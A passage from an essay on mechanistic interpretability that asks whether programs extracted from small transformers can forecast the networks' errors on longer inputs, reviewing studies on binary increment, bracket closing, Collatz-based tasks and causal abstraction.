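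Choosing less accurate networks also helps, and the decompilation study contains some candidates. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of eight tasks. On interleaved majority, none of the ten was more than 90% accurate at lengths 101 to 150, but two could be decompiled. On copying in reverse, nine could be decompiled but only eight were more than 90% accurate. So at least three networks have both an extracted program and a fair number of errors to forecast, unless their accuracy was very close to 90%. The study doesn't report whether the programs reproduce those errors.

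Testing on ten thousand strings can establish that one program describes one network well, but a claim about the extraction method needs tests on many networks, because results can vary with the seed. Of the ten copying networks, seven could be decompiled, and they yielded three different programs.

### Programs that abstain

Some programs give no single answer on certain inputs. The copying program produces a tie on some strings with repeated tokens, and code that lists positions one by one has no entry for positions beyond its list. Researchers may also let a program abstain when its top two symbols are almost equally likely.

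If the score excludes abstentions, a program can pass without forecasting any of the network's failures. Suppose program B abstains on the 110 inputs where its output differs from the correct answer. It then answers 890 inputs and matches the network on 840 of them, or 94.4%. It passes the threshold because it omits every failure forecast, including the 50 that were exactly right. The correct algorithm also scores 94.4% on those 890 inputs.

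The frozen program should include the rule for abstaining, and the report should give the share of inputs the program answers and score the baselines on those same inputs. Counting every abstention as a mismatch gives a useful lower limit on the match rate. Partial credit is reasonable when the program gives several possible outputs. For the tie between 23 and 9, a program could get half a point if the network outputs either one, since it has narrowed 150 numbers down to two.

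A failed extraction amounts to abstaining on every input. The decompilation study's average match accuracy of 95% covers only networks that yielded a program. Extraction yielded no program for five of the 14 formal languages on which a network generalised. Readers need both this count and the average to judge how often the method will provide a usable forecast.

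## Failures forecast from a reconstructed mechanism

Nobody seems to have tested how well a decompiled program predicts a network's errors at held-out lengths. But in a few studies, researchers have worked out how a network solves a task and linked the mechanism to particular mistakes. Sometimes they used the mechanism to find the mistakes, but more often they saw the mistakes first and then explained them. Explaining known mistakes is easier because researchers can look for a mechanism that fits them.

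### Adding one to a binary number

A function is structurally recursive if it handles an input by calling itself on a smaller part of that input. Adding one to a binary number can work this way. If the last digit is 0, the function changes it to 1 and stops. If the last digit is 1, the function changes it to 0 and calls itself on the remaining digits. The recursion depth is the number of 1s at the end of the input, so 1011 has depth two and becomes 1100.

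Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small transformers on this task, with two layers to read the input and two to write the answer. The largest training set contained the numbers from 1 to 131,072. One version of the network reads and writes numbers in the usual order, so it has to write the first digits of the answer before the digits where the recursion would start. The leading 1 has a different symbol from any later 1.

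The researchers formed a hypothesis from the attention patterns and then interfered with the network while it was writing. When they corrupted digits it had already written, it could still write the rest correctly. When they moved the position vector that normally comes just before the run of changed digits, the network started writing a 1 followed by 0s at the new place. It was relying on positions more than on the digits there. From this they reconstructed a shortcut that involves no recursion:

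1. Work out how long the answer will be, and find the last 0 in the input.
2. Copy everything before that 0.
3. Write a 1 in place of the 0.
4. Write 0s until the answer is long enough.

Given 1011, the network copies the first 1, replaces the 0 with a 1 and changes the remaining digits to 0s, which gives 1100. This works for every number that contains a 0.

For a given number of digits, the recursion is deepest when every digit is 1, and then there is no 0 to replace. The correct answer to 111 is 1000, which has only 0s after the leading 1. Step 3 always writes an ordinary 1 after the copied part, so a network that follows the shortcut must get every number made up only of 1s wrong.

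It does. Zhang and colleagues report two figures, which count different things:

- The network fails on 100% of the numbers made up entirely of 1s. This is the share of forecast failures that occur.
- In 91% of the failures, the answer has one 0 too few. For 111, the network would write 100, which is 4 instead of 8. This is the share of failures with one particular wrong output, for networks trained at the higher of two learning rates.

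In the abstract, the researchers describe the second figure, 91%, as the share of failure cases "correctly" predicted, which is generous. The shortcut implies that the network will fail, but it doesn't clearly imply this wrong answer. Taken literally, it would start the answer with an ordinary 1. The researchers learned from observing the network that it looks for a position before the start of the number, treats the two symbols for 1 as close candidates, outputs the leading 1 and stops a digit early. Their pseudocode can't produce this behaviour by itself, because the function that finds the important positions is named but not defined.

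The 100% also rests on few distinct inputs, since there is only one all-ones number of each length. A later version of the study, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2024), describes tests on numbers of 18 to 41 digits, a range that contains 24 all-ones numbers.

The researchers probably found the failures before they could explain them. In the 2024 version, they write that they "noticed" constant failures close to the maximum depth, then say their analysis lets them predict these failures. Later in the paper, they argue that one can't identify the difficult cases beforehand without understanding the network's algorithm. That seems too strong, because plotting accuracy against recursion depth reveals the failures without any knowledge of the mechanism. A careful tester might also try all-ones numbers anyway,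 since they are the only numbers whose successor has an extra digit.

Such a tester would have to choose the all-ones numbers deliberately. Only 17 of the 131,072 training numbers consist entirely of 1s, so a network could fail on all of them and still be more than 99.98% accurate in training. A random 41-digit number has about a one in a trillion chance of being all 1s. The shortcut fails because of the missing 0, not because many of the test numbers are longer than any in training.

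Two further results support the study's account. Adding extra copies of the difficult cases to the training data greatly improved performance on them and had little effect on other inputs. This fits the diagnosis, although extra training might help whatever the mechanism was. The second result comes from networks that write the last digit first. According to the reconstruction, these networks write 0s until they have written a 1, then copy the rest of the input. Changing one of the early 0s to a 1 should therefore make the network start copying too soon. When the researchers made this change, the network copied the remaining digits perfectly in about 93% of cases.

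The shortcut varies between networks trained on the same task. At the higher learning rate, one attention head specialised in tracking the start of the recursion. At a low learning rate, this head did not appear, and the networks followed the shortcut less reliably on longer numbers. A forecast made for one network could therefore fail for another trained on the same data.

### A depth signal that fades with length

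In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used a reconstructed mechanism to forecast a failure. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest networks). Having fewer connections makes it easier to trace what each part does.

One of their tasks is to close a list in Python. A flat list needs one closing bracket, and a nested list needs two. To find the part of the network that does this, the researchers searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. They then simplified the result by hand and checked their descriptions of the components by intervening on them. The circuit works in three steps:

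1. Each opening bracket produces a signal.
2. An attention head averages this signal over the whole context, with nearly equal weight on every token. The average stands for the nesting depth.
3. A later head compares the average with a threshold and calls for a double bracket if it is high enough.

The network judges nesting depth from an average rather than a count, and Gao and colleagues predicted two ways this could cause errors. Extra opening brackets earlier in the text should raise the average and make a flat list look nested. When they added a code comment with unmatched brackets, the network closed a flat list twice. Making a nested list very long should lower the average and make the list look flat, and the full, unpruned network began to close long nested lists with a single bracket. The error tracked the strength of the depth signal.

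The same attack worked on ordinary dense transformers of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had traced. So the mechanism in one network led to a correct forecast about others, though those networks may fail on long lists for different reasons.

Here the forecast seems to have come first, since the researchers call the failure "surprising" and say they found it using the circuit. They forecast only the direction of the failure, not the length at which the network would start to err or how often it would err. The lists are longer than ordinary examples of the task, but the researchers don't claim that the lists exceed the lengths in the network's training data.

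If an opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0, the average over a context of N tokens is 1/N for a flat list with one opening bracket and 2/N for a nested list with two. The difference is 1/N, which falls from 0.02 at N = 50 to 0.0067 at N = 150.

Suppose the threshold is 0.03. At 50 tokens, the flat list gives 0.02 and the nested list 0.04, so the network closes both correctly. At 150 tokens, the nested list gives only 0.013, so the network closes it with only one bracket. A fixed threshold also fails in very short contexts, since at 20 tokens the flat list gives 0.05 and the network closes it with two brackets. With exactly one or two opening brackets, this simplified circuit works only between 34 and 66 tokens. The real threshold is gradual, and real code contains other brackets, but one could still measure the network's threshold and forecast a range of lengths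 in the same way.

### Dilution in the program for brackets of depth four

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' program for brackets nested at most four deep also compares averages. Its condition for another opening bracket is

share of openings − share of closings < 4 × share of the start marker.

What follows is a derivation from this rule, not a result that anyone has reported.

The start marker's share is 1/N, so multiplying both sides by N gives #open − #close < 4, which is correct at every length. Dilution shrinks both sides equally, so an exact version of the program makes no errors on long strings. The gap between a permitted and a forbidden opening still shrinks:

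| | 50 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in shares at depth 3 (opening permitted) | 0.060 | 0.0200 |
| Difference in shares at depth 4 (opening forbidden) | 0.080 | 0.0267 |
| Limit set by the start marker | 0.080 | 0.0267 |
| Gap between depths 3 and 4 | 0.020 | 0.0067 |

A network computes the comparison with a smooth function and limited precision, so it is more likely to make an error when the gap is one third as wide.

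If the network used a fixed threshold instead of the start marker, it would do much worse. A threshold of 0.07 separates depths 3 and 4 at 50 tokens, but at 150 tokens it permits an opening at any depth up to 10. This rule would have caused errors in training even on short strings, because the network has to list the permitted symbols at every position, and N is different at each one. This may be why the network learned to compare against the start marker.

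The network's task accuracy at lengths 101 to 150 is 98.3%, which is far too high for a fixed threshold but compatible with the program's rule and a little dilution. A string counts as correct only if every position is right, so 98.3% corresponds to about one error in 7,300 positions, if strings average about 125 positions and errors are independent.

Whether dilution causes these errors is an open question, but the explanation can be tested. If it is right, errors should become more common towards the end of long strings and cluster at depths where being off by one changes the answer. Depths 3 and 4 differ in whether another opening is permitted, and depths 0 and 1 differ in whether a closing is. At depth 2, being off by one changes neither, so errors should be rare. If they were just as common there, dilution would be a poor explanation.

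The frozen program might reproduce the network's errors if it keeps the network's own learned step for the comparison. If a researcher has replaced that step with an exact inequality, the program will forecast no errors, and its match accuracy will still be about 98%.

### A count with no label

A Transformer Program's code always agrees with its discrete network, so running the code forecasts every error the network makes. It remains to be seen whether a person can anticipate an error by reading the code.

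Lee and colleagues studied a network that outputs, for each value in a list, how often that value occurs. The network was correct on every list in a random test sample. They then used a solver, which searches systematically for inputs that violate a specification, and found that the network fails on a list of seven 4s, where it outputs six at every position instead of seven.

The reason is in the code. One line marks every position that holds a 4, and another adds up the marks and correctly gets seven. The final step then chooses the highest-scoring answer from a list of labels. These run only from one to six because they come from the training data, which contained no example with the answer seven.

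This implies that every list in which a value occurs seven times will get a wrong answer, whatever the rest of the program does. Someone could have forecast this from the list of labels alone, but the solver found the error first and the researchers read the code afterwards. The input is rare but no longer than those in training, which had up to seven values. A random list of seven values drawn from six symbols has a one in 46,656 chance of containing the same value seven times.

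The missing label also accounts for only some of the errors. Lee and colleagues ran another network, trained the same way from a different random seed, on every possible list of one to seven values. It failed on 42 lists, including all six in which a value occurs seven times. In the other 36, a value occurs six times, and the correct label was available. The network answered the remaining 180 lists with a value that occurs six times correctly. A forecast based on the missing label would have predicted only six of the 42 failures.

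The summary "the program counts and then reports the count" is too simple. After the researchers added examples with larger counts to the training data and retrained the network, it correctly answered seven. But in the retrained program, the count of seven by itself favours the answer six, so a forecast from that count alone would have been wrong. The program also adds up the counts at all seven positions, and this total of 49 changes the answer from six to seven.

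A harder task shows that having exact code for a network can still leave us far from understanding it. The network must list the distinct values in its input from most to least frequent. For 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the answer should be 4 3 1, but the program gives 4 4 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second position and found that the program correctly counts four 4s there. Without this count, the correct answer, 3, would narrowly beat 4, with a score of 15.89 to 15.80. But the learned weight on the count lowers the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program outputs 4.

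This fully explains the final choice on one input, but a reader can't use it to predict which other lists will produce errors. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and the researchers say they haven't recovered its full ranking algorithm. A person would have to run the program to forecast its answer on a new list.

### Rules taken from the outputs

Researchers can also find regular errors without looking inside a network. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, did this for a calculation based on the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. Their networks take an odd number and have to give the result of two loops:

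1. Apply (3n + 1)/2 until the number is even. This takes k steps.
2. Halve the number until it is odd. This takes k′ steps.

Starting from 53, the first loop gives 80 after one step. The second loop then gives 40, 20, 10 and 5, so k = 1, k′ = 4 and the answer is 5. The last binary digits of the starting number determine both k and k′, and k is the number of 1s at the end.

The researchers trained 56 networks on odd numbers up to 10¹², each with the numbers written in a different base from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 99.7%. All the networks learned the combinations of k and k′ in the same order, starting with short loops. They were right on almost all inputs with a combination they had learned and wrong on almost all others.

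In odd bases, the wrong answers are often the correct answer multiplied by a power of two, as if the network had stopped the second loop too early. The base-27 network handles up to three halvings when k = 1. If it followed this pattern on 53, it would stop after three and answer 10 instead of 5.

This network has learned k up to 4, and the largest k′ it can handle is 3 for k = 1, 2 for k = 2, and 1 for k = 3 or 4. These limits describe the whole pattern. Half of all odd numbers have k = 1, a quarter have k = 2 and so on, and k′ independently follows the same distribution. One can then calculate how often each outcome should occur and compare that with the figures Charton and Narayanan report.

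| Inputs | Outcome under the rule | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| k and k′ both within the learned range | correct | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| k within the range, k′ too large | correct answer times a power of two | 21.9% | 21.6% |
| k of 5 or more | wrong, output not specified | 6.3% | 7.0% |

The rule also holds for individual inputs. When k is within the range and k′ is too large, 99% of the network's answers are the correct answer times a power of two, and the rule predicts which power.

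In most even bases the rule is less exact. Correct answers are always odd, and in an even base a network can ensure that its answer is odd by making the last digit odd. Its wrong answers therefore usually differ by a small odd number from the correct answer times a power of two. Exact and near multiples make up about 80% of errors across most bases, and the researchers account for about 90% when they include some further patterns.

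They also cite a similar result from Charton's earlier work on networks that compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Three deterministic rules explain those networks' errors. The networks learn to group pairs of numbers that share a common divisor, and the groups depend on the base in which the numbers are written, whereas the Collatz networks learn in the same order in every base.

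Charton and Narayanan derived their rules after seeing the errors, and tested the networks on numbers from the same range as the training data, so the rules are a fit rather than a forecast. The fit is probably reliable, because the rule for a network like the base-27 one consists of only five small numbers. Since k and k′ depend only on how a number ends, the rule also implies that the same endings should succeed and fail for numbers above 10¹², unless the extra digits cause new problems.

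### What an extracted program would have to add

If a rule inferred from a network's outputs can predict both which inputs fail and what wrong answers result, a program extracted from the weights must do more to justify the effort of extracting it. Such a rule could serve as another baseline. One team would get the network's outputs on short inputs, and another would get the same outputs and the weights. Comparing their forecasts of errors on longer inputs would show whether the weights helped.

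Another network can also serve as a baseline. Charton and Narayanan compared the base-15 and base-17 networks on the same 100,000 inputs. Both failed on 16,955 of them, and only one of the two failed on another 2,048. So someone who knows where one network fails can predict about 94% of the other's failures without knowing how either works. An accurate forecast of failures may come largely from knowing which inputs are hard to learn, rather than from understanding the network's mechanism.

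Examining a network's internals helps most with predicting failures that haven't yet appeared in its outputs. The circuit gave Gao and colleagues a reason to suspect that their network was computing an average instead of a count, which they would not have had from its answers on short, tidy lists alone. Similarly, the list of labels in the counting program reveals an error that a perfect test score had hidden.

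Internals can also separate mechanisms that produce the same outputs. Charton and Narayanan say that their observations give a full account of the algorithms the networks learned, and describe the networks as performing the right calculation with the wrong loop lengths. But there is a formula that gives the answer directly from n, k and k′:

((3/2)ᵏ (n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′

A network could make the same errors without running any loop, by recognising the ending of a number, looking up k and k′ and applying this formula. To find out which procedure a network uses, someone would have to examine its internals or intervene on them.

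### How few forecasts came first

| Study | Source of the account | Were the failures known first? | What is unusual about the failing inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | interventions on the network | apparently yes | every digit is 1 |
| Gao and colleagues | pruned circuit | no | long lists, or stray brackets before the list |
| Lee and colleagues | extracted code | yes | one value occurs six or seven times |
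| Charton and Narayanan | outputs only | yes | at least one of the two loops is long |

In all four studies, the network follows a fairly definite rule that works on common inputs but fails when some quantity goes outside a certain range. That quantity may be the length of a run of 1s or of a loop, a number of tokens, or a count. Sequence length directly causes the failure only in the list-closing task. In the other tasks, longer inputs matter mainly because they allow more extreme values, though a random sample of long inputs may contain few of them.

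Only Gao and colleagues clearly used a mechanism to forecast a failure they hadn't yet seen, and they forecast a tendency without giving a rate. Successful explanations of errors are also more likely to be published than failed ones. We can't use four or five studies with regular errors to estimate how often a trained network's errors are regular enough to forecast, or how often a plausible mechanism implies a failure that never happens.

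## When a correct forecast rests on a wrong mechanism

A program could forecast a network's mistakes at held-out lengths even if the network makes them by a different mechanism. Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch between forecasting and mechanism, but they studied a population of networks rather than an extracted program, and they varied the structure of the inputs, not their length.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

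They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. There are two candidate rules:

- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- The nesting rule accepts it only if it is also properly nested.

Every training string either satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule or breaks both, so a network can get all of them right with either rule. To find out which rule a network had learned, Li and colleagues used 1,000 strings like `)(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but starts with a closing one. All of these strings satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule.

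The networks differed in depth, number of heads, random seeds and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights). All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the unfamiliar ones, 66 accepted everything, as the counting rule does, and 28 rejected at least 90%. The rest fell in between.

Eighteen one-layer networks accepted an unfamiliar string whenever its first bracket was an opening one. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies about half of the unbalanced ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit left over from earlier in training, which the networks suppress only on familiar inputs. If so, causal pruning on familiar inputs would delete the circuit, and the extracted program would give the wrong forecast for unfamiliar ones.

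### Forecasting the rule from attention

These networks give their verdict at an end marker, so Li and colleagues examined where each head directs its attention from there. They call a position a violation if the closings up to and including it outnumber the openings. In)((), the third symbol is the only one. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention weights on violations from its weights on all other positions, in either direction. A "hierarchical" head does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Nearly all such heads belong to one of two types:

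- Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations.
- Sign-matching heads give more weight to violations if the whole string has more closings than openings, and to the other positions if it doesn't.

The forecast is that a network with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings will follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because two-layer networks tend towards nesting anyway and only 2% lean clearly towards counting.

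Li and colleagues also made forecasts for held-out networks. They scored these forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Basis of the forecast | Random held-out networks | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
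| Fifteen statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first column, forecasts based only on how each network was configured do better than forecasts based on looking inside it. Part of the 0.85 comes from depth, because one-layer networks never learn nesting and never have hierarchical heads. The second column compares networks of the same depth and weight decay, so 0.73 is the better estimate of what the heads add, which is a real but modest gain. The forecast covers only which rule a network follows, so it doesn't identify which strings the many networks that follow neither rule cleanly will get wrong.

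### What ablation did

To test whether these attention patterns cause the behaviour, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the tokens. A transformer can in principle still apply the nesting rule under this restriction. Networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, which suggests that those heads support the nesting rule, while networks with sign-matching heads became better at it. Both types of head correlate about equally with nesting, yet the sign-matching heads suppress it. Replacing attention with its average pattern, or altering one head at a time, gave the same result.

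For this comparison, Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, whereas the forecasts used heads classified on familiar ones. When they classified heads on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The two classifications differ partly because 25% of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings favour violations on unfamiliar ones. The study therefore shows that an attention pattern can accompany a rule and suppress it, but not that the evidence used for the forecasts worked against the predicted rule.

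Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings correlated weakly, at 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable elsewhere. The correlation may also be low because accuracy on familiar strings barely changed. Either way, the result supports the worry that pruning based only on familiar inputs can remove parts that matter on others.

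### English questions

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. In training sentences such as "The cat does chase the birds that do sing", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so a network forms the right question whether it learns to move the first auxiliary to the front or the main one. The two rules give different results for "The cat that doesn't sleep does purr". A network that moves the first auxiliary begins its question with "Doesn't", and a network that moves the main one begins with "Does".

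In 59 of the 79 networks, an early head gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary on most familiar sentences. On unfamiliar sentences, 76% of these 59 favoured the main auxiliary, and those made up 85% of all the networks that did. This implies that about 53 of the 79 networks (67%) favoured it, including about 40% of the 20 without the head. Knowing that a network has the head therefore raises the probability that it favours the main auxiliary from 67% to 76%. The AUROC on held-out networks was 0.76.

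Ablating these heads changed the networks' preference by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Here the head predicts the rule but does not noticeably support or suppress it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that it can happen, not as a general result.

### Forecasts across networks and within one network

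In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They predicted which answers the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would get right after its prompts were changed in ways such as adding typos, translating them or, in one case, making them longer.

Using familiar prompts, they first located the internal activity that carries an intermediate result of the task. For each new prompt, they copied that activity into the model's runs on several familiar prompts it had answered correctly. If the answers changed as the intermediate result implied, they predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly. This method did best on eight of the ten changes they tested, ahead of the model's own confidence and of predictors trained on internal activity with no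 known causal role. (Like the confidence baseline, it requires running the model on the new prompt.)

Some activity in early layers had large causal effects on the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes it whether or not the final answer is right.

I think the two studies are consistent because they predict different things. One can use any by-product that tends to appear alongside a rule to forecast which rule each of many networks follows. Forecasting which inputs a single network gets wrong requires something that varies from input to input with the success of the computation, and the natural place to look for it is in the parts of the network that perform the computation. An extracted program makes the second kind of forecast, so Li and colleagues' success with by-products gives it only limited support.

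### Prediction or real causes

Li and colleagues describe their goal as instrumentalist. Instrumentalists hold that a theory should predict what we can observe, and that its terms needn't name real things. On this view, a useful theory of a network can include hierarchical structure even if no part of the network applies the nesting rule as the theory suggests. Li and colleagues point out that geneticists also use correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers.

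Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for more. For them, a valid mechanistic explanation has to meet four criteria:

- It explains the network itself, not a larger system built around it.
- It refers to real entities in the network.
- It gives an unbroken chain of causes from input to output.
- It makes claims that tests could refute.

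An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate activity it implies also closely matches the network's at each layer, over a stated distribution of data. Li and colleagues' attention patterns fail the third criterion, which requires a chain of causes, because they have only been shown to correlate with the nesting rule.

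Prediction is still important in this framework. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), distinguishes accuracy, the probability an explanation gives to the data it was fitted to, from fruitfulness, the probability it gives to data that weren't available at the time. The strict test on longer inputs measures fruitfulness. The paper ranks fruitfulness among the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but only causal explanations that are open to refutation qualify for the comparison.

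Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one, makes the causal demand precise. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set it out, one needs a translation τ from states of the network to states of the program, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the program. The network L implements the program H if

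τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the translation covers. In other words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and applies it to the program.

Changing the input is an intervention in this framework. The forecasting test therefore checks part of the same equation, because it changes only the inputs and compares only the outputs.

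### A failed intervention can mislead too

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the input (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for the others, so the network is always right.

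Suppose someone claims that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. We can test this by running the network on (0, 1) but overwriting h₁ with 0.60, its value from (1, 1). If the claim is true, the network now holds two 1s and should output yes. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs no.

The program "store both inputs, then check that both are 1" nevertheless describes this network correctly. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals the first input, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals the second. If the tester swaps the first combination instead of h₁, the network answers yes, as the program predicts. The original test failed because the tester swapped h₁, which is a mixture of the two inputs.

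Allowing any translation, however, makes the test too permissive. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, sufficiently complicated translations can map any network to any algorithm, so passing every intervention would be no evidence for the interpretation. Researchers therefore have to limit the permitted translations before testing, just as they have to freeze the program.

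Decompilation has an advantage here because it ties variables in a D-RASP program to particular routes through the network. In the six-line copying program, for example, the variable a1 holds the token before each position. On the input 14 23 6 9, the program writes 14 and then 23. If the a1 values from the input 23 6 14 9 replace those in this run and nothing else changes, the only input position with 14 in a1 is the one holding 9, so the program writes 9 after the first 14 in the output. Overwriting the output of the corresponding head would test whether the network does the same, and one could repeat the test on long strings with a frozen program.

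### Why several programs can fit one network

Even perfect scores on both kinds of test may not identify a single program. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched exhaustively for explanations.

They found 85 different parts of the network that each computed the function perfectly alone, and each part could be consistently read as logic gates in more than 500 ways on average. They also tested two candidate algorithms, and each passed every intervention at some places in the network, 159 in total. Across many small networks, the number of explanations grew quickly with network size but fell when a network learned several functions at once.

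Exclusive or is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, so there are no unfamiliar ones on which rival programs could disagree. A network could compute it as "at least one is true, but not both" or as "the first is true and the second isn't, or the reverse". These procedures always give the same output, so only evidence from inside the network could favour one of them. In sequence tasks, longer inputs can rule out many rival programs, but not ones whose outputs always match.

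Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since a rival explanation may have only one more component. They suggest that researchers might instead accept several explanations if each is good enough for predicting or controlling the network. This is reasonable for an auditor who only wants to know where a network will fail, because programs that always produce the same outputs give the same forecast.

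### Good forecasts, failed interventions

Suppose the copying program forecasts the network's errors on long strings very well, but the network still writes 23 instead of 9 after the swap described above.

An instrumentalist would keep forecasting with the program, since its record on unfamiliar inputs is unaffected. The program would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria, and so not a valid account of the mechanism. Someone using causal abstraction would first check, using only the translations permitted beforehand, whether the network stores the previous token somewhere else. If that search failed, they would conclude that the network doesn't implement the program under any of those translations.

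I agree with the causal side that if researchers claim the program is the algorithm the network runs, failed interventions count against that claim however good the forecasts are. The program may still be useful. But if it doesn't describe the mechanism, the main reason to trust it at untested lengths is that it has worked so far. Such a record can be fragile. In Li and colleagues' study, the AUROC of the configuration-based forecasts fell from 0.95 to 0.54 when the networks came from an unseen configuration. Using such a program to guide repairs to the network would also be risky.

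### Good mechanism, bad forecast

Conversely, a program may correctly describe the steps a network performs and still give bad forecasts because it leaves out how the network carries them out.

Normalisation is one possible cause, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues attribute mismatches on long inputs to it. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li and Boduljak, 2025) found that the outputs of attention vary less as sequences get longer, even in current language models. Later layers then receive values unlike those in training. Adding a normalisation step after attention made small networks generalise much better to longer inputs on two lookup tasks, but didn't remove the problem completely.

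Limited numerical precision can have a similar effect. Suppose a network checks whether more than half of the symbols in a string are a's, and stores the share of a's with eight significant binary digits. The first number above 0.5 that it can store is 0.5 + 1/256. If a string has more than 512 symbols and the number of a's is one more than half its length, the share rounds to exactly 0.5, so the network would compute a tie where the program would answer yes.

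Untrained position vectors are a third possible cause if training didn't use random offsets.

Researchers can test these explanations separately. To test positions, they can place a short string late in the window. If the network fails there too, length isn't the problem. To test precision, they can rerun the network's arithmetic with more digits. To test normalisation, they can fix the scale at its value on short inputs and check whether the network's outputs match the program's again.

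If one of these changes restores agreement, the program probably described the procedure correctly and the forecast failed because of the omitted detail. An auditor who relied on the program would still have been wrong about the network. Researchers can add the missing detail to the program, but they have to freeze the new version and test it on fresh inputs. Otherwise they could explain away any failure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's preference for explanations that are "hard to vary" is meant to discourage this. Their measure subtracts an explanation's complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, so a patch has to improve accuracy enough to offset the complexity it adds.

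### Can an explanation hold only within a range?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness relative to a distribution of data, so a program can be a faithful account of a network on strings of up to 50 tokens and a bad one at 150. A defender of such a program could fairly argue, in principle, that it was never meant to cover long inputs, and a failure at 150 wouldn't refute the narrower claim that it is faithful up to 50.

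But the defender has to state the range before the test. Suppose a program fails at length 120, and its defender then restricts it to lengths up to 100. If it next fails at 90, the defender can lower the limit to 80. No result could refute such a program, so it would no longer meet the fourth criterion. Someone deciding whether to rely on the program for an input of length 70 also couldn't know whether the next restriction would exclude that length.

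Restricting an interpretation to a range of input lengths may not be enough either. Li and colleagues' familiar and unfamiliar strings both have at most 40 brackets. On the familiar ones, the counting rule matches all the networks almost perfectly, including those that follow the nesting rule on the unfamiliar ones. The counting rule would therefore be a wrong account of a nesting network even if it were limited to strings of up to 40 brackets. The correct range would be strings that satisfy both rules or neither. A useful statement of range has to name the property that matters, such as nesting depth or repeated tokens, and readers must be able to check that property without running the network.

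Causal evidence from familiar inputs also may not hold elsewhere. A quarter of the sign-matching heads changed their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, so a researcher would need to test a head again before claiming that it plays the same role there. Researchers can avoid that work by limiting the program to familiar inputs, but then they can't claim that it forecasts the network's behaviour on other inputs.

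## What the test can do for an audit

An auditor may have to predict how a system will behave in new conditions. A program that had passed the forecasting test would help, because the auditor could run it on new kinds of input and see where the system is likely to go wrong. Without such a program, auditors have to rely on weaker evidence, the simplest being whether extracting a program from the system succeeds at all.

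### Failed extraction as a warning sign

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues list 31 networks trained on algorithmic tasks. They could decompile 13 of them, and all 13 were more than 90% accurate at lengths 101 to 150. The other 18 all scored below 90%. On this list, decompilation failed for every network that breaks on longer inputs and for no others.

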